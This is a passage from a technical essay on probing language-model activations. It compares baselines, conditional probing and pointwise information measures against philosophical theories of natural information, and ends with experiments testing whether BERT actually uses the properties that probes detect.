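By the data-processing inequality, it cannot be negative. It is also a conditional mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about T from learning R when one already knows c(R):

I(T; R | c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R, c(R)).

Since c(R) is computed from R, anyone who knows R also knows c(R). The last term is therefore H(T | R), and the right-hand side equals the gain.

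Suppose the control function returns the word itself, and the activation identifies the whole sentence and the word's position in it. The gain is then the information that the rest of the sentence adds about the word's part of speech. This amount is a property of English, so it is the same for every layer that gives each word in context a distinct activation. The equal-information theorem therefore still applies even after subtracting a baseline.

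### Results for multilingual BERT

Real probes only approximate these quantities. For English part of speech, the best probe leaves 0.39 bits of uncertainty given fastText embeddings and 0.23 bits given BERT's activations. The estimated gain is therefore 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the labels' 3.61 bits of entropy.

Pimentel and colleagues also tested dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between a word and its head, such as subject or object. The probe received the vectors of both words. For English, the entropy was 4.48 bits, with 1.00 bits left given fastText and 0.45 given BERT. The gain of 0.55 bits is 12.2% of the entropy, the highest share in any of the eleven languages. These are the estimated gains in bits:

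| Language | Part of speech, over fastText | Part of speech, over one-hot | Dependency label, over fastText |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Basque | −0.06 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| English | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | −0.06 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Korean | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Marathi | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | −0.11 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | −0.00 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
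| Turkish | −0.13 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

For part of speech, the gain over fastText is positive in only five languages. The paper concludes that the task is a poor test of what BERT's activations add, because a word's part of speech is rarely ambiguous.

How small BERT's gains over fastText look depends on the denominator. For English dependency labels, the gain is 12.2% of the label entropy, or about 16% of the 3.48 bits that fastText provides. The paper describes this result as 12% more information than fastText provides, but the correct figure for that comparison is about 16%. BERT also removes 55% of the uncertainty that fastText leaves about dependency labels, and 41% of what it leaves about part of speech.

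### Why an estimated gain can be negative

Each measured cross-entropy exceeds the true conditional entropy by the probe's KL divergence. Subtracting the cross-entropy for the activations from the one for the baseline gives

estimated gain = true gain + KL(baseline probe) − KL(activation probe).

The estimate is negative when the activation probe's KL exceeds the baseline probe's by more than the true gain. In Basque, where the estimate is −0.06 bits, the activation probe's KL must be at least 0.06 bits higher than the fastText probe's, apart from sampling error. FastText embeddings already place similar words near each other, so to match them the activation probe has to learn from a few tens of thousands of examples what the word is and how words group into parts of speech. Training set size alone doesn't explain the signs, since the estimate is negative in Finnish with about 163,000 training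 words and positive in Marathi with about 3,000.

A positive estimate of the gain is no more reliable than a negative one. A single probe can only underestimate mutual information, so its result is a lower bound, but the gain is a difference between two probes' results and can be too high or too low. In English, the estimated gain is 0.16 bits over fastText, 0.41 over one-hot vectors and 0.48 over random vectors. The true gain must be the same in all three cases, because each kind of vector identifies the word, provided that different words get different vectors. The spread of 0.32 bits therefore comes from the baseline probes, which do badly on words they have not seen in training when similar words don't have similar vectors.

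The gain also can't exceed H(T | W), the uncertainty about the tag that remains once one knows the word. Counting tags for each word in the English corpus gives an estimate of 0.26 bits. This suggests that the two larger estimates are too high, but it isn't a firm limit. Estimates from such counts tend to be too low, since a word that occurs once never looks ambiguous.

### Giving one probe both inputs

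Pimentel and colleagues train one probe on the baseline and another on the activation, then subtract one result from the other. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) notes that this can hide what the activation adds. In its hypothetical example, an activation encodes part of speech only for words whose identity doesn't determine it. Since such words are rare, a probe on this activation would do worse than a probe on word embeddings, even though the activation supplies the information the embeddings lack.

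Their method, conditional probing, gives the activation probe the baseline as well. One probe receives the baseline B joined to a vector of zeros, and the other receives B joined to the activation R. The difference in cross-entropy estimates the conditional V-information, where V is the set of allowed decoders:

I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R).

Suppose a label consists of two independent fair bits. A linear probe can read only the first bit from the baseline and only the second from the activation. A probe on either input alone leaves one bit of uncertainty, so the difference in uncertainty between the two probes is zero. A probe with both inputs leaves no uncertainty, so the activation's V-information about the label, conditional on the baseline, is one bit.

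With unlimited decoders, the two methods agree whenever the baseline is a function of the activation, because the decoder can compute B from R for itself. A linear probe may be unable to do so. The conditional result then exceeds the separate comparison by

H_V(T | R) − H_V(T | B, R),

which is how much the baseline still helps someone who already has the activation.

Like ordinary V-information, the conditional version cannot be negative if the decoders can ignore the activation. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of decoder networks with a frozen random first layer, which fail this condition because that layer mixes the two inputs before any trainable weight can separate them.

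### Layers of ELMo and RoBERTa

Hewitt and Liang had suspected that ELMo's first layer predicts part of speech better than its second partly because word identity is easier to read from it. Hewitt and colleagues tested this with linear probes, using ELMo's word embeddings as the baseline. With separate probes, the first layer adds 0.20 bits and the second 0.16. With conditional probing, they add 0.22 and 0.20, so the gap shrinks by half. For dependency labels, the gap shrinks from 0.18 bits to 0.13, which leaves the first layer with a real advantage. Differences of 0.01 bits mean little here, because the estimates are inexact. On sentiment, for example, the first layer's conditional result is 0.17 bits and its separate result is 0.18, but with exact values the conditional result could not be the lower of the two.

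RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT with twelve layers above its word embeddings, shows the effect more clearly. The values below are in bits, calculated from the cross-entropies in the paper:

| RoBERTa layer | Part of speech, separate | Part of speech, conditional | Dependency label, separate | Dependency label, conditional |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.194 | 0.641 | 0.703 |
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.226 | 0.841 | 0.873 |
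| 8 | 0.207 | 0.227 | 0.835 | 0.868 |
| 12 | 0.175 | 0.219 | 0.722 | 0.784 |

With separate probes, information about part of speech seems to fall by a fifth between layer 4 and the last layer. Conditional probing shows almost no decline, because the word embedding also provides most of the information that is lost, while the information from context stays usable through the last layer. Conditioning reduces the decline for dependency labels but does not eliminate it. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning does not change the pattern across layers.

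### Floors and ceilings

A baseline shows where to start counting but not how much there was to gain. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, a preprint by an independent researcher, proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the best score achievable from a declared set of simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best achievable from everything the network receives. The distance between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

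(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The Othello network shows how much the floor matters. In Othello, a player who places a disc flips the opposing discs that it traps. Garg computed three floors from the list of moves without ever working out the flips. The simplest uses only the move number and the square's position on the board. A richer one adds details of the most recent moves, and the richest also includes whether anyone has played on the square, which player did so and how long ago. The ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. Against these floors, the same probe accuracies recover very different shares of the headroom:

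| Information in the floor | Floor accuracy (black or white) | Linear probe, black or white (accuracy 0.745) | Nonlinear probe, black or white (0.892) | Linear probe, mine or theirs (0.986) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Move number and position | 0.62 | 33% | 72% | 96% |
| Plus recent moves | 0.66 | 24% | 68% | 96% |
| Plus who placed each disc | 0.80 | −30% | 45% | 92% |

Every labelling scheme includes a third option for empty squares, and the baseline accuracies for "mine" and "theirs" are almost the same as those for colour. The linear probe for colour is less accurate than someone who remembers where the discs were placed but ignores all flips. The probe for "mine" and "theirs" is far more accurate than such a person could be, so its accuracy depends on the effects of flips.

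When a probe's gain falls on new data, comparing it with the ceiling shows whether the data contain less information to recover. Garg trained small transformers to estimate an effect from the results of several studies, and probed them for the total precision of the evidence. This precision depends on each study's sampling variance, which the model receives, and on how much the true effect varies between studies, which the model has to infer from the results. The floor uses only the sampling variances. On new data with much more sampling noise, the studies contained less evidence about how much the effect varied, and the headroom between the floor and the ceiling fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The conditional gain of a linear probe fell from an R² of 0.58 to 0.31, but the share of the headroom it recovered stayed at 95%.

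Garg also computed floors for published probes of language models. In an earlier study, probes had predicted the coordinates of places from Llama-2's activations at their names. For places around the world, short strings of letters from the names alone gave an R² of 0.61. The probes reached 0.88 on the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.91 on the 70-billion-parameter one, gains of 70% and 77% of the headroom. For places in New York City, whose names often include boroughs and numbers, the spelling gave 0.33, and the probes reached 0.22 on the smaller model and 0.36 on the larger. These probes are therefore no evidence of a map of the city.

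Garg acknowledges that the geography floors measure what a decoder can learn from a name's spelling using only the probe's training data, and that the headroom above them includes what the language model learned in its own training. The letter strings in a name nearly always identify it, so an ideal decoder that knew geography could locate the place from them as well as from the activations. A stronger decoder might raise the floors. Nobody can estimate the ceiling for these probes, so Garg sets it to 1, which lowers the shares.

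Dividing by the headroom is unreliable when the headroom is small. Probes on Llama-2-Chat identify the age, gender, education and social status of simulated users with 94–98% accuracy, but a baseline that uses only the wording of the conversations reaches 92–98%. For education, the probe scores 96% and the baseline 97%, so the probe's share of the headroom is −24%. Garg recommends comparing the raw scores in such cases.

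### Baselines as background data

These methods make a probe's result relative to what one already knows, as graded accounts of natural information also do. Stegmann quotes the definition that Andrea Scarantino and Gualtiero Piccinini gave in 2010, on which a signal carries natural information about a state of affairs that is more probable with the signal than without it. Scarantino's later account makes the background explicit. A signal r carries information about a fact, relative to background data d, when it changes the fact's probability given those data:

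P(fact | r, d) ≠ P(fact | d).

Conditional mutual information, I(T; R | B), is an average of such changes. For each baseline value b and activation r, the KL divergence measures how far the label probabilities given both b and r differ from those given b alone. The divergence is zero if the activation leaves every label's probability unchanged, and positive otherwise. The average is therefore positive exactly when some activations carry information, in Scarantino's sense, relative to the baseline value that occurs with them, which serves as d.

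The single unit discussed above has 0.21 bits of mutual information with number, but it adds less when the background data include the subject noun. A noun like "dog" or "dogs" already determines the number, so the unit adds nothing in those sentences. If one sentence in a hundred has a noun like "sheep", which is equally often singular and plural, and the unit has the same error rates there, it carries 0.53 bits in the "sheep" sentences and about 0.005 bits on average over all sentences. If the background data include the entire input, the unit carries no information, because the input determines the unit's state and learning that state cannot change any probability.

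The same unit therefore carries a moderate amount of information about number, hardly any, or none, depending on the background data. All three results are correct, because each is relative to a different background. The claim that a layer "contains information about number" is incomplete without a specified background.

Background data can also increase the information a signal carries. If each Othello player is equally likely to be next to move and to own a given disc, learning that the disc is "mine" (owned by the player next to move) reveals its colour only to someone who knows whose turn it is. Such an increase is possible when the background comes from outside the activation, but not with a control function, because c(R) is part of what R already provides and the gain is therefore at most I(T; R).

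Conditional probing with a linear probe misses this kind of information. The probe adds a score computed from the baseline to one computed from the activation, so the activation's contribution can't depend on the baseline. Garg used the richest Othello floor as the baseline for linear probes. For colour, adding the activation changed their accuracy from 0.768 to 0.767, and Garg concludes that the activation adds nothing beyond the placement of discs. But the baseline included the move number, which usually indicates whose turn it is, and two linear probes, one for each player's turns, should predict colour nearly as well as "mine" and "theirs". Training a separate probe for each value of the background data would match Scarantino's definition more closely. That is easy for two players but impractical for a vocabulary of thousands of words, most of them rare.

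### Whether any baseline is privileged

Even without a baseline, mutual information depends on the population of sentences, which sets the starting frequencies of the labels, so omitting the baseline does not avoid the choice. The philosophical accounts have the same difficulty. Stegmann describes how the philosopher Ruth Millikan kept returning to the question of which reference class a correlation belongs to, and gave up the view that natural information is an objective commodity in the world.

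The full input is a less arbitrary choice of background, because it is the only one that includes everything the network was given. But relative to the full input, every activation carries zero information about every property, so the full input can serve as a ceiling but not as a baseline.

Word embeddings are a natural baseline for asking what a network's layers add, since they are the first layer's input. They are less suitable for asking what information is available to the downstream system, the part of the network that takes the probed activation as its input. In RoBERTa, layer 9 receives the activations of layer 8 and has no separate copy of the embeddings. Conditional probing gives the probe that copy, so layer 8's score does not fall when information about the word becomes hard to read from its activations. Conditioning would therefore hide the decline that separate probes find in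 later layers, which is relevant to a question about the downstream system.

Millikan's earlier account suggests another way to choose the background. She required a correlation strong enough to have influenced how organisms use a sign, through learning or natural selection. On Stegmann's reading, this makes natural information a relation between a sign, what it signifies and a user. The background can then be whatever the user has access to besides the sign. For an activation, the user would be the downstream system, and the background would be the other activations that system receives, including those at other positions. This choice does not depend on the researcher's interests, but it only makes sense if the downstream system uses the activation.

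When the question doesn't single out one baseline, Garg recommends choosing a series of increasingly rich baselines before looking at the probe scores, then reporting results for all of them. In the Othello case, this would prevent a researcher from reporting only that a linear probe recovers a third of the headroom for colour, when the same probe scores below a baseline that includes one more fact about the moves.

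## How much one activation says

Mutual information and usable information are averages over many sentences, and description length is a total over a whole set of labels. The figure of 0.21 bits for the single unit therefore doesn't measure what the unit's activity conveyed about the subject of a particular sentence. Informational content belongs to particular states, so a measure must give a value for each activation even to approximate it. Several measures do this, but they differ on which of the unit's two states carries more information.

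### Dretske's objection to averages

Engineers need the statistics of the whole channel because they have to design a code that works for all the messages people might send. Dretske observes that communication theory considers particular signals only to compute those statistics. Information in the ordinary sense belongs to individual events, such as a footprint, a gesture or a burst of firing in a nerve cell, and only these have a content that a sentence can express. Even for a single event, the amount of information doesn't determine the content. In Dretske's example, the throw of a die generates log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits whether the result is a three or a five, but we learn something different from each.

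Dretske's condition for content uses the conditional probabilities from which information theory computes its averages. Scarantino reports that Dretske also used them in his 1981 book to measure how much information a single signal carries. Dretske took the surprisal of the state that occurred, which is −log₂ of its probability, and subtracted the uncertainty that remains after the signal arrives.

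This measure goes wrong for the unit. Suppose the subject is plural but the unit is inactive. The surprisal of a plural subject is −log₂ 0.1 ≈ 3.32 bits and the remaining uncertainty is 0.095 bits, so the signal supposedly carries 3.23 bits about the subject being plural. Yet inactivity lowers the probability of a plural subject from 0.1 to 0.012. Scarantino traces the fault to the remaining uncertainty, which is itself an average over everything that might be true given the signal and so is the same whichever state occurred. He replaces Dretske's measure with one that Fano published in 1961:

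log₂ [p(state given signal) / p(state)].

This measure is positive if the signal makes the state more probable, negative if it makes the state less probable, and zero if the probability doesn't change. It is −3.04 bits for the inactive unit and a plural subject. Both measures equal the mutual information when averaged over all combinations of signal and state, so the average would not have revealed the fault.

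### Skyrms's list of changes

In 2010 the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed that the content of a signal consists in how it changes probabilities. Scarantino writes this content as a list of Fano's log ratios, with one entry for each possible state. When the unit is active, the entries are

- plural: log₂(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ +2.32 bits
- singular: log₂(0.5 / 0.9) ≈ −0.85 bits.

When it is inactive, they are −3.04 bits for plural and +0.13 bits for singular.

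Skyrms also gives an overall amount for each signal. It is the average of the entries, weighted by the probabilities after the signal, and it equals the KL divergence of those probabilities from the prior, meaning the label frequencies before the signal. For the active unit it is 0.5 × 2.32 − 0.5 × 0.85 ≈ 0.74 bits. For the inactive unit it is 0.988 × 0.134 − 0.012 × 3.04 ≈ 0.10 bits. Weighting these amounts by how often each state occurs gives back the mutual information:

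0.18 × 0.74 + 0.82 × 0.10 ≈ 0.21 bits.

The active state is much rarer than the inactive one but changes the probabilities by nearly eight times as much.

The lists also distinguish units with similar averages. The plural-only unit, which is active for half of plural subjects and no singular ones, has 0.19 bits of mutual information with number, almost as much as the original unit. But when it is active, its entries are +3.32 bits for plural and minus infinity for singular, because the probability of singular falls to zero.

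Scarantino has two objections to Skyrms's list. A list of numbers doesn't specify which states the numbers belong to, so a unit that responded to past tense with the same probabilities would have the same content as the unit for grammatical number. Skyrms could easily fix this by naming the states. The list also omits the final probabilities, which a receiver needs in order to know what the world is probably like.

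With two labels, the final probabilities can be worked out from the list. The active unit multiplies the probability of plural by 5 and that of singular by 0.556, and the results add up to 1 only if the prior for plural was 0.1, which makes its final probability 0.5. With three labels, the list no longer determines the final probabilities. Suppose a signal doubles the probability of "noun", halves that of "verb" and leaves "other" unchanged, so its list is +1, −1 and 0 bits. Priors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give a final probability of 0.2 for "noun", while priors of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 give 0.6. Since most probing tasks have more than two labels, Scarantino is right to include both the changes and the final probabilities in his definition of content.

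Final probabilities alone would not be enough either. Dretske suggested that a signal that gives a state a probability of 0.8 carries the information that the state probably holds. Scarantino generalizes this to a list of final probabilities, but he objects that even an irrelevant signal would then have content. For example, a unit that responded at random would have the content that the subject is singular with probability 0.9, although that figure comes entirely from the label frequencies.

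For whole activations, Skyrms's list is no more useful than mutual information for comparing layers. If an activation identifies its sentence and the sentence determines the label, the true label's entry is its surprisal and every other entry is minus infinity. The list is therefore the same at every layer that keeps sentences distinct. Signals that retain less information, such as the state of one unit or the output of a limited probe, can give less extreme lists.

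### Pointwise V-information

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, divided V-information into values for single examples. They wanted to measure how hard each text in a dataset is for a given kind of model, but their definition also applies to a probe whose input is an activation. Let g be the best decoder in V without the activation and g′ the best decoder with it. For an activation r with true label t, the pointwise V-information is

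log₂ g′[r](t) − log₂ g[∅](t),

where ∅ stands for the missing input. It measures how much the activation raises the log-probability of the correct answer. Its average over all examples is the V-information.

The connection with Skyrms's list depends on calibration. A probe is calibrated if, for example, half of the activations to which it gives a plural probability of 0.5 really do have plural subjects. Its stated probabilities are then the true probabilities given its output. If g also matches the label frequencies, the pointwise V-information is the entry for the true label in Skyrms's list, with the probe's output as the signal. For the two-state unit, the calibrated probe's output and the unit's state are equivalent signals, so the values come directly from the lists:

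| Unit | Subject | Sentences per 1,000 | Pointwise V-information, bits |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Active | Plural | 90 | +2.32 |
| Active | Singular | 90 | −0.85 |
| Inactive | Plural | 10 | −3.04 |
| Inactive | Singular | 810 | +0.13 |

The average over the 1,000 sentences is again 0.21 bits.

Without calibration, the values partly reflect the probe's errors. If an overconfident probe assigns plural a probability of 0.9 whenever the unit is active, the values for those sentences become +3.17 and −3.17 bits and average zero, even though the unit hasn't changed.

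### What a negative value means

A negative value means that the decoder would have given the correct answer a higher probability without the activation. V-information can't be negative, but single values are negative in 100 of the 1,000 sentences, because the decoder must make the same prediction for all sentences with the same unit state. When the unit is active, the decoder gains 2.32 bits on each plural subject and loses 0.85 on each singular one. If the decoder is calibrated, the expected value for each state of the unit is the divergence of the decoder's prediction from the prior, which can't be negative.

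Negative values can also come from a poor probe or a wrong label. Ethayarajh and colleagues examined the sentences with the lowest values in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, and found that some were mislabelled. The lowest value they list is −4.6 bits, for "Wash you!", labelled "ungrammatical". The model gave that label about 25 times less probability with the sentence as input than without it. Nobody can tell from the value alone whether the sentence, the model or the annotator is at fault, so someone has to read the example.

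A negative value doesn't imply a wrong guess either. If an activation lowers the probability of singular from 0.9 to 0.8 and the subject is singular, the value is −0.17 bits, but "singular" is still the best guess. An activation can also raise the probability of plural from 0.1 to 0.4 for a plural subject, a gain of 2 bits, and leave "singular" as the best guess. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that predictions began to go wrong at a similar value in three datasets, about 0.5 bits. This can't be a general threshold, because in the unit example the best guess changes when each label has a probability of 0.5, where the value is 2.32 bits for a plural subject and −0.85 bits for a singular one.

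Each value also depends on the population. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that "That was great!" with the label "positive" could come from restaurant or film reviews, and would probably have a different value in each. If half of all subjects were plural and the unit had the same error rates, an active unit would give +0.85 bits for plural and −2.32 for singular. The choice of model matters more for some data than for others. Correlations between the values from different models were above 0.80 on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, but only 0.40 to 0.65 on CoLA.

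Researchers have used pointwise values mostly to study data. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) used them to filter human preference data and found that language models trained on the filtered data performed better. Frey and Ethayarajh calculated a value for each Etsy listing to compare listings from different periods while controlling for other differences between them. In probing, the same calculation could identify the sentences in which an activation points away from the true label.

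### Harding's measure of certainty

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) points out that mutual information is undefined for a single activation, or trivially zero, because learning a value that never varies cannot reduce uncertainty. She concludes that an activation is informative only relative to a way of decoding the whole set of activations it belongs to. For a given probe, she defines the information in one activation as the negative entropy of the probe's prediction. The maximum is zero, when the probe assigns 100% to one label, and the minimum is −log₂ K, when it assigns equal probability to all K labels.

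Harding's argument shows that a single activation needs a background of other possible activations, but not that it needs a decoder. Skyrms's list includes that background in its probabilities without using a decoder. A decoder is needed because, without one, the list for a whole activation is the same at every layer.

In the unit example, Harding's measure ranks the active and inactive states in the opposite order from divergence from the prior. The active unit leads to a prediction split evenly between the two labels, so it scores −1 bit, the lowest possible score with two labels. The inactive unit scores −0.095 bits. The label frequencies alone would score −0.469 bits, so by this measure the active unit provides less information than no signal.

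| Measure, in bits | Active unit | Inactive unit | Needed besides the probe's prediction |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Negative entropy | −1.00 | −0.095 | Nothing |
| Divergence from the prior | 0.74 | 0.10 | Label frequencies |
| Pointwise V-information | +2.32 or −0.85 | −3.04 or +0.13 | Label frequencies and the true label |

The two rankings differ only because plural subjects are rare. If K labels are equally common, the divergence of a prediction from the prior is log₂ K minus the prediction's entropy. This is Harding's measure plus a constant, so the two measures rank activations identically. If the labels are not equally common, a surprising signal can move the prediction far from the prior and still give it higher entropy than the prior.

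Harding's measure is therefore the right one for finding how certain a probe is about an activation. Harding defines it independently of the true label, so researchers can compute it for new, unlabeled text and could use it to find sentences on which the probe is undecided. It doesn't show whether the probe's certainty is justified, because a certain probe scores equally high whether it is right or wrong.

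Divergence from the prior is a better measure of how much an activation changed the probabilities. It is zero when the activation is irrelevant, whereas Harding's measure would still reflect the label frequencies. This matters because she plans to use her measure to check whether an intervention on a network has removed information about a property. She counts information as removed only if the probe's entropy rises. When the unit is active, the probe's entropy is already at its maximum of 1 bit, so no intervention on it could meet this criterion, and restoring the prediction to the label frequencies would count as adding information.

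One advantage of changes in certainty over divergences is that the changes from a series of signals sum to the overall change. Suppose the active unit raises the probability of plural from 0.1 to 0.5 and a later signal returns it to 0.1. The changes in entropy cancel, as they should if the aim is to measure how much certainty the receiver has gained overall. The divergences are 0.74 and 0.53 bits, a total of 1.27, although the receiver is back where it started.

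Pointwise V-information also shows whether the change was towards the true label. It is the only measure in the table that distinguishes the 90 plural subjects that activate the unit from the 90 singular ones. But it requires the true label, so a researcher can't compute it for unlabelled text.

### Whether information has to be true

When one of the 90 singular subjects activates the unit, the activity makes it more likely that the subject is plural, even though it isn't. It is a philosophical question whether the activity still carries information about the subject being plural.

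Dretske held that information is never false, so misinformation is not a kind of information. His main reason was that information must be able to provide knowledge, and nobody can know something false.

In *Information Without Truth*, Scarantino and Piccinini (2010) argue that a signal can carry natural information about something that is not so. A patient with spots is more likely to have measles, although mumps occasionally causes spots too. On their view, a mumps patient's spots still carry information about measles. Their reason is that a theory that recognized only true information couldn't fully explain behaviour. Animals survive by responding to imperfect correlations, and some of their mistakes, such as running from a harmless animal that sounds like a predator, occur because they received probabilistic information about an event that didn't happen.

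The disagreement is narrower than it seems, because Scarantino and Piccinini distinguish information *that* the subject is plural from information *about* its being plural. They agree with Dretske that information that the subject is plural requires the subject to be plural. They also quote his remark that information about something comes in degrees, while information that something is so does not. They conclude that he never held the stronger view they reject.

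Cohen and Meskin's theory, which Scarantino and Piccinini discuss, is a clearer opposing view. On this theory, a signal carries information about a fact only if the signal would not have occurred had the fact been otherwise. Changing "dogs" to "dog" and rerunning the sentence tests something close to this in a network. If the unit becomes inactive, its activity on the original sentence plausibly carried information about the subject being plural, even though its activity in general leaves a plural subject no more likely than a singular one. Activity on a singular subject always fails the test, because the unit is active without a plural subject.

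Stegmann compares how probabilistic theories treat such "wild" cases, in which the sign occurs without what it usually accompanies. For the 90 singular subjects, the theories give three different answers:

- Shea's theory seems to imply that the active unit carries the false information that the subject is plural. Critics object that natural information should not be capable of being false.
- On Millikan's earlier account, a sign carries information only when it is connected with its object in the usual way, so these 90 cases carry none. Stegmann replies that this undermines the idea that an imperfect correlation is enough.
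- On Scarantino and Piccinini's account, the unit carries the information that a plural subject has become more probable. This is true even when the subject is singular.

The last answer explains how information about a false state of affairs can be true, but it needs careful wording. Scarantino and Piccinini write that a ringing doorbell carries the information that a visitor is *probably* at the door. But their definition requires only that the probability increase, not that it become high. The active unit makes a plural subject five times as likely, which brings the odds only to even. We can therefore conclude that a plural subject is more likely than before, but not that the subject is probably plural.

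Skyrms's list is consistent with Scarantino and Piccinini's account. The active unit's entry for plural is +2.32 bits in all 180 sentences, including the 90 with singular subjects. Pointwise V-information scores the same probabilities against the true label, giving −0.85 bits for each of those 90.

A calibrated probe whose output meets Dretske's condition cannot produce a negative value. If the output makes a label certain, that label is the true one, so the value is the label's surprisal, which is positive. The measures still don't refute Dretske, because he could accept every number as an amount of information without treating it as content.

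### From a list to a proposition

The list for the active unit is the same for every sentence that activates it, so it cannot be true of one and false of another. Skyrms emphasized that his notion of content lacks the form of a proposition. Scarantino considers this difference from Dretske superficial, since the list can be turned into a statement, for example that plural has gained 2.32 bits and singular has lost 0.85. But this statement is about probabilities in the population, and it holds for all 180 sentences that activate the unit. It remains true when a sentence's subject is singular, so it isn't the claim that this subject is plural.

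Getting such a claim from the list requires a rule for selecting a state. Skyrms's own rule removes only the states that have probability zero given the signal. For the active unit, this leaves "singular or plural", which is always true and therefore uninformative. The plural-only unit would have the content "plural" when active, but it is never active for a singular subject. Because the rule never removes a state that is still possible, it never produces a false content. Scarantino credits the philosopher Jonathan Birch with raising this problem.

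Other rules allow error. Choosing the label whose probability rises most gives "plural" for the active unit, which is false in 90 sentences. Choosing the most probable label gives a tie. Usher's theory, which Artiga and Sebastián describe, compares log ratios in both directions. A signal represents a state if that state makes the signal more likely than any other state does, and the signal makes the state more likely than any other signal does. The active unit passes both tests for plural, since 0.9 exceeds 0.1 and 0.5 exceeds 0.012. These rules assign different contents to the same signal, so the probabilities alone don't determine what it represents.

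Some philosophers look beyond the current probabilities for a reason to prefer one rule. *Propositional Content in Signalling Systems* bases content on the information a signal would carry at the nearest stable arrangement in which different states have different signals, so a signal can have false content now. *Neural Signaling of Probabilistic Vectors* (2022) argues against Skyrms that the content of neural firing patterns depends on how later processing uses their information to produce successful behaviour. On this view, the later layers would be relevant to the unit's content. Two networks with the same list of probability changes could use the unit differently. Later layers that chose a plural verb whenever the unit was active would be treating its activity as a sign that the subject is plural, while layers that weighed it against other evidence might be treating it as even odds.

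## Whether the network uses what the probe finds

Researchers train a probe without looking at what the network does with the activation, so the probe's score doesn't show whether later layers use an active unit as a sign of a plural subject, combine it with other evidence or ignore it. To study whether networks use a property, they have trained networks on tasks for which it is irrelevant, and have removed properties from the activations of existing networks to see whether the output changes.

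### Training without the property

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, worked with networks that read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. From a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs, they selected 69,652 in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense doesn't vary in this selection, so it has zero entropy and can't help a network choose an answer. They made two similar selections, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on samples of the full dataset that matched each selection in size.

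They then probed the networks on other sentences, half of them with each value of the property. The words that revealed the property in the probe's training data did not appear in its test data, so memorizing them could not help. For a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence, the probe's accuracies, in percent, were these:

| Property | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
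|---|---:|---:|
| Tense | 82.93 | 82.79 |
| Subject number | 79.53 | 78.81 |
| Object number | 76.11 | 75.48 |

Across all four networks they tried, making the property useless never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 points.

Much of this information came from the word embeddings, which had been pretrained on other text. On the full dataset, starting from random embeddings lowered the accuracy for tense from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even with random embeddings, accuracy was about the same for networks trained only on the past tense (63.1%) as for those trained on mixed tenses (63.8%).

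The selections probably contained some errors, because the rules for detecting tense agreed with the reference labels only 89% of the time. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task. They trained a network to classify whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. They inserted a c at a random later position in half of the strings, so the c had no connection with the answer. A probe could still detect the c with accuracy well above chance. Networks with fewer units solved the task equally well but kept less information about the c. Training did not penalize keeping this information, so networks with spare capacity could retain it.

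These were recurrent networks and simple sums of word vectors. If a transformer gives every prompt a different last-token activation, that activation must contain the information about whether the prompt has a c, whatever the transformer's task. So for transformers, the only question is how easy such information is to read.

### Removing a property

The experiments in *Amnesic Probing* start from a trained network, BERT, and take a property out of its last layer. The researchers first train a linear probe for the property. Let w be a direction the probe relies on, scaled to length 1. They replace every activation h with

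h − (w·h)w,

which sets the component along w to zero for every input. They then train a new probe on the altered activations, remove its directions too, and continue until a linear probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, BERT's output layer predicts words from what remains.

Any change to an activation could harm the predictions, so a control removes the same number of random directions. Without any removal, BERT's accuracy was about 94%. The other figures, also in percent, were these:

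| Property | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A linear probe identifies the starts and ends of phrases far more accurately than guessing, which is right 59% of the time for both. Yet removing this information from BERT's representations slightly improves its word prediction. The removal also hardly changes the probabilities BERT gives to words, with a KL divergence from the original probabilities of 0.01, compared with 8.53 when dependency labels are removed. BERT therefore does not seem to use information about phrase boundaries at this point in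 the network.

This result depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict. Here it could, so it could mostly copy the word. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7% before they removed anything. Removing information about phrase starts and ends then lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with about 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. The probe's accuracy for phrase starts was almost the same in both settings (85.5% and 85.1%), although BERT apparently made slight use of the information only when it couldn't see the word.

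The effect of removing information also depends on the layer it is removed from. After the last layer, only the output layer can still use the information. When the word was hidden, removing information about phrase boundaries did the most harm in layers 5 to 7. Information that goes unused after the last layer may therefore be left over from earlier layers that used it.

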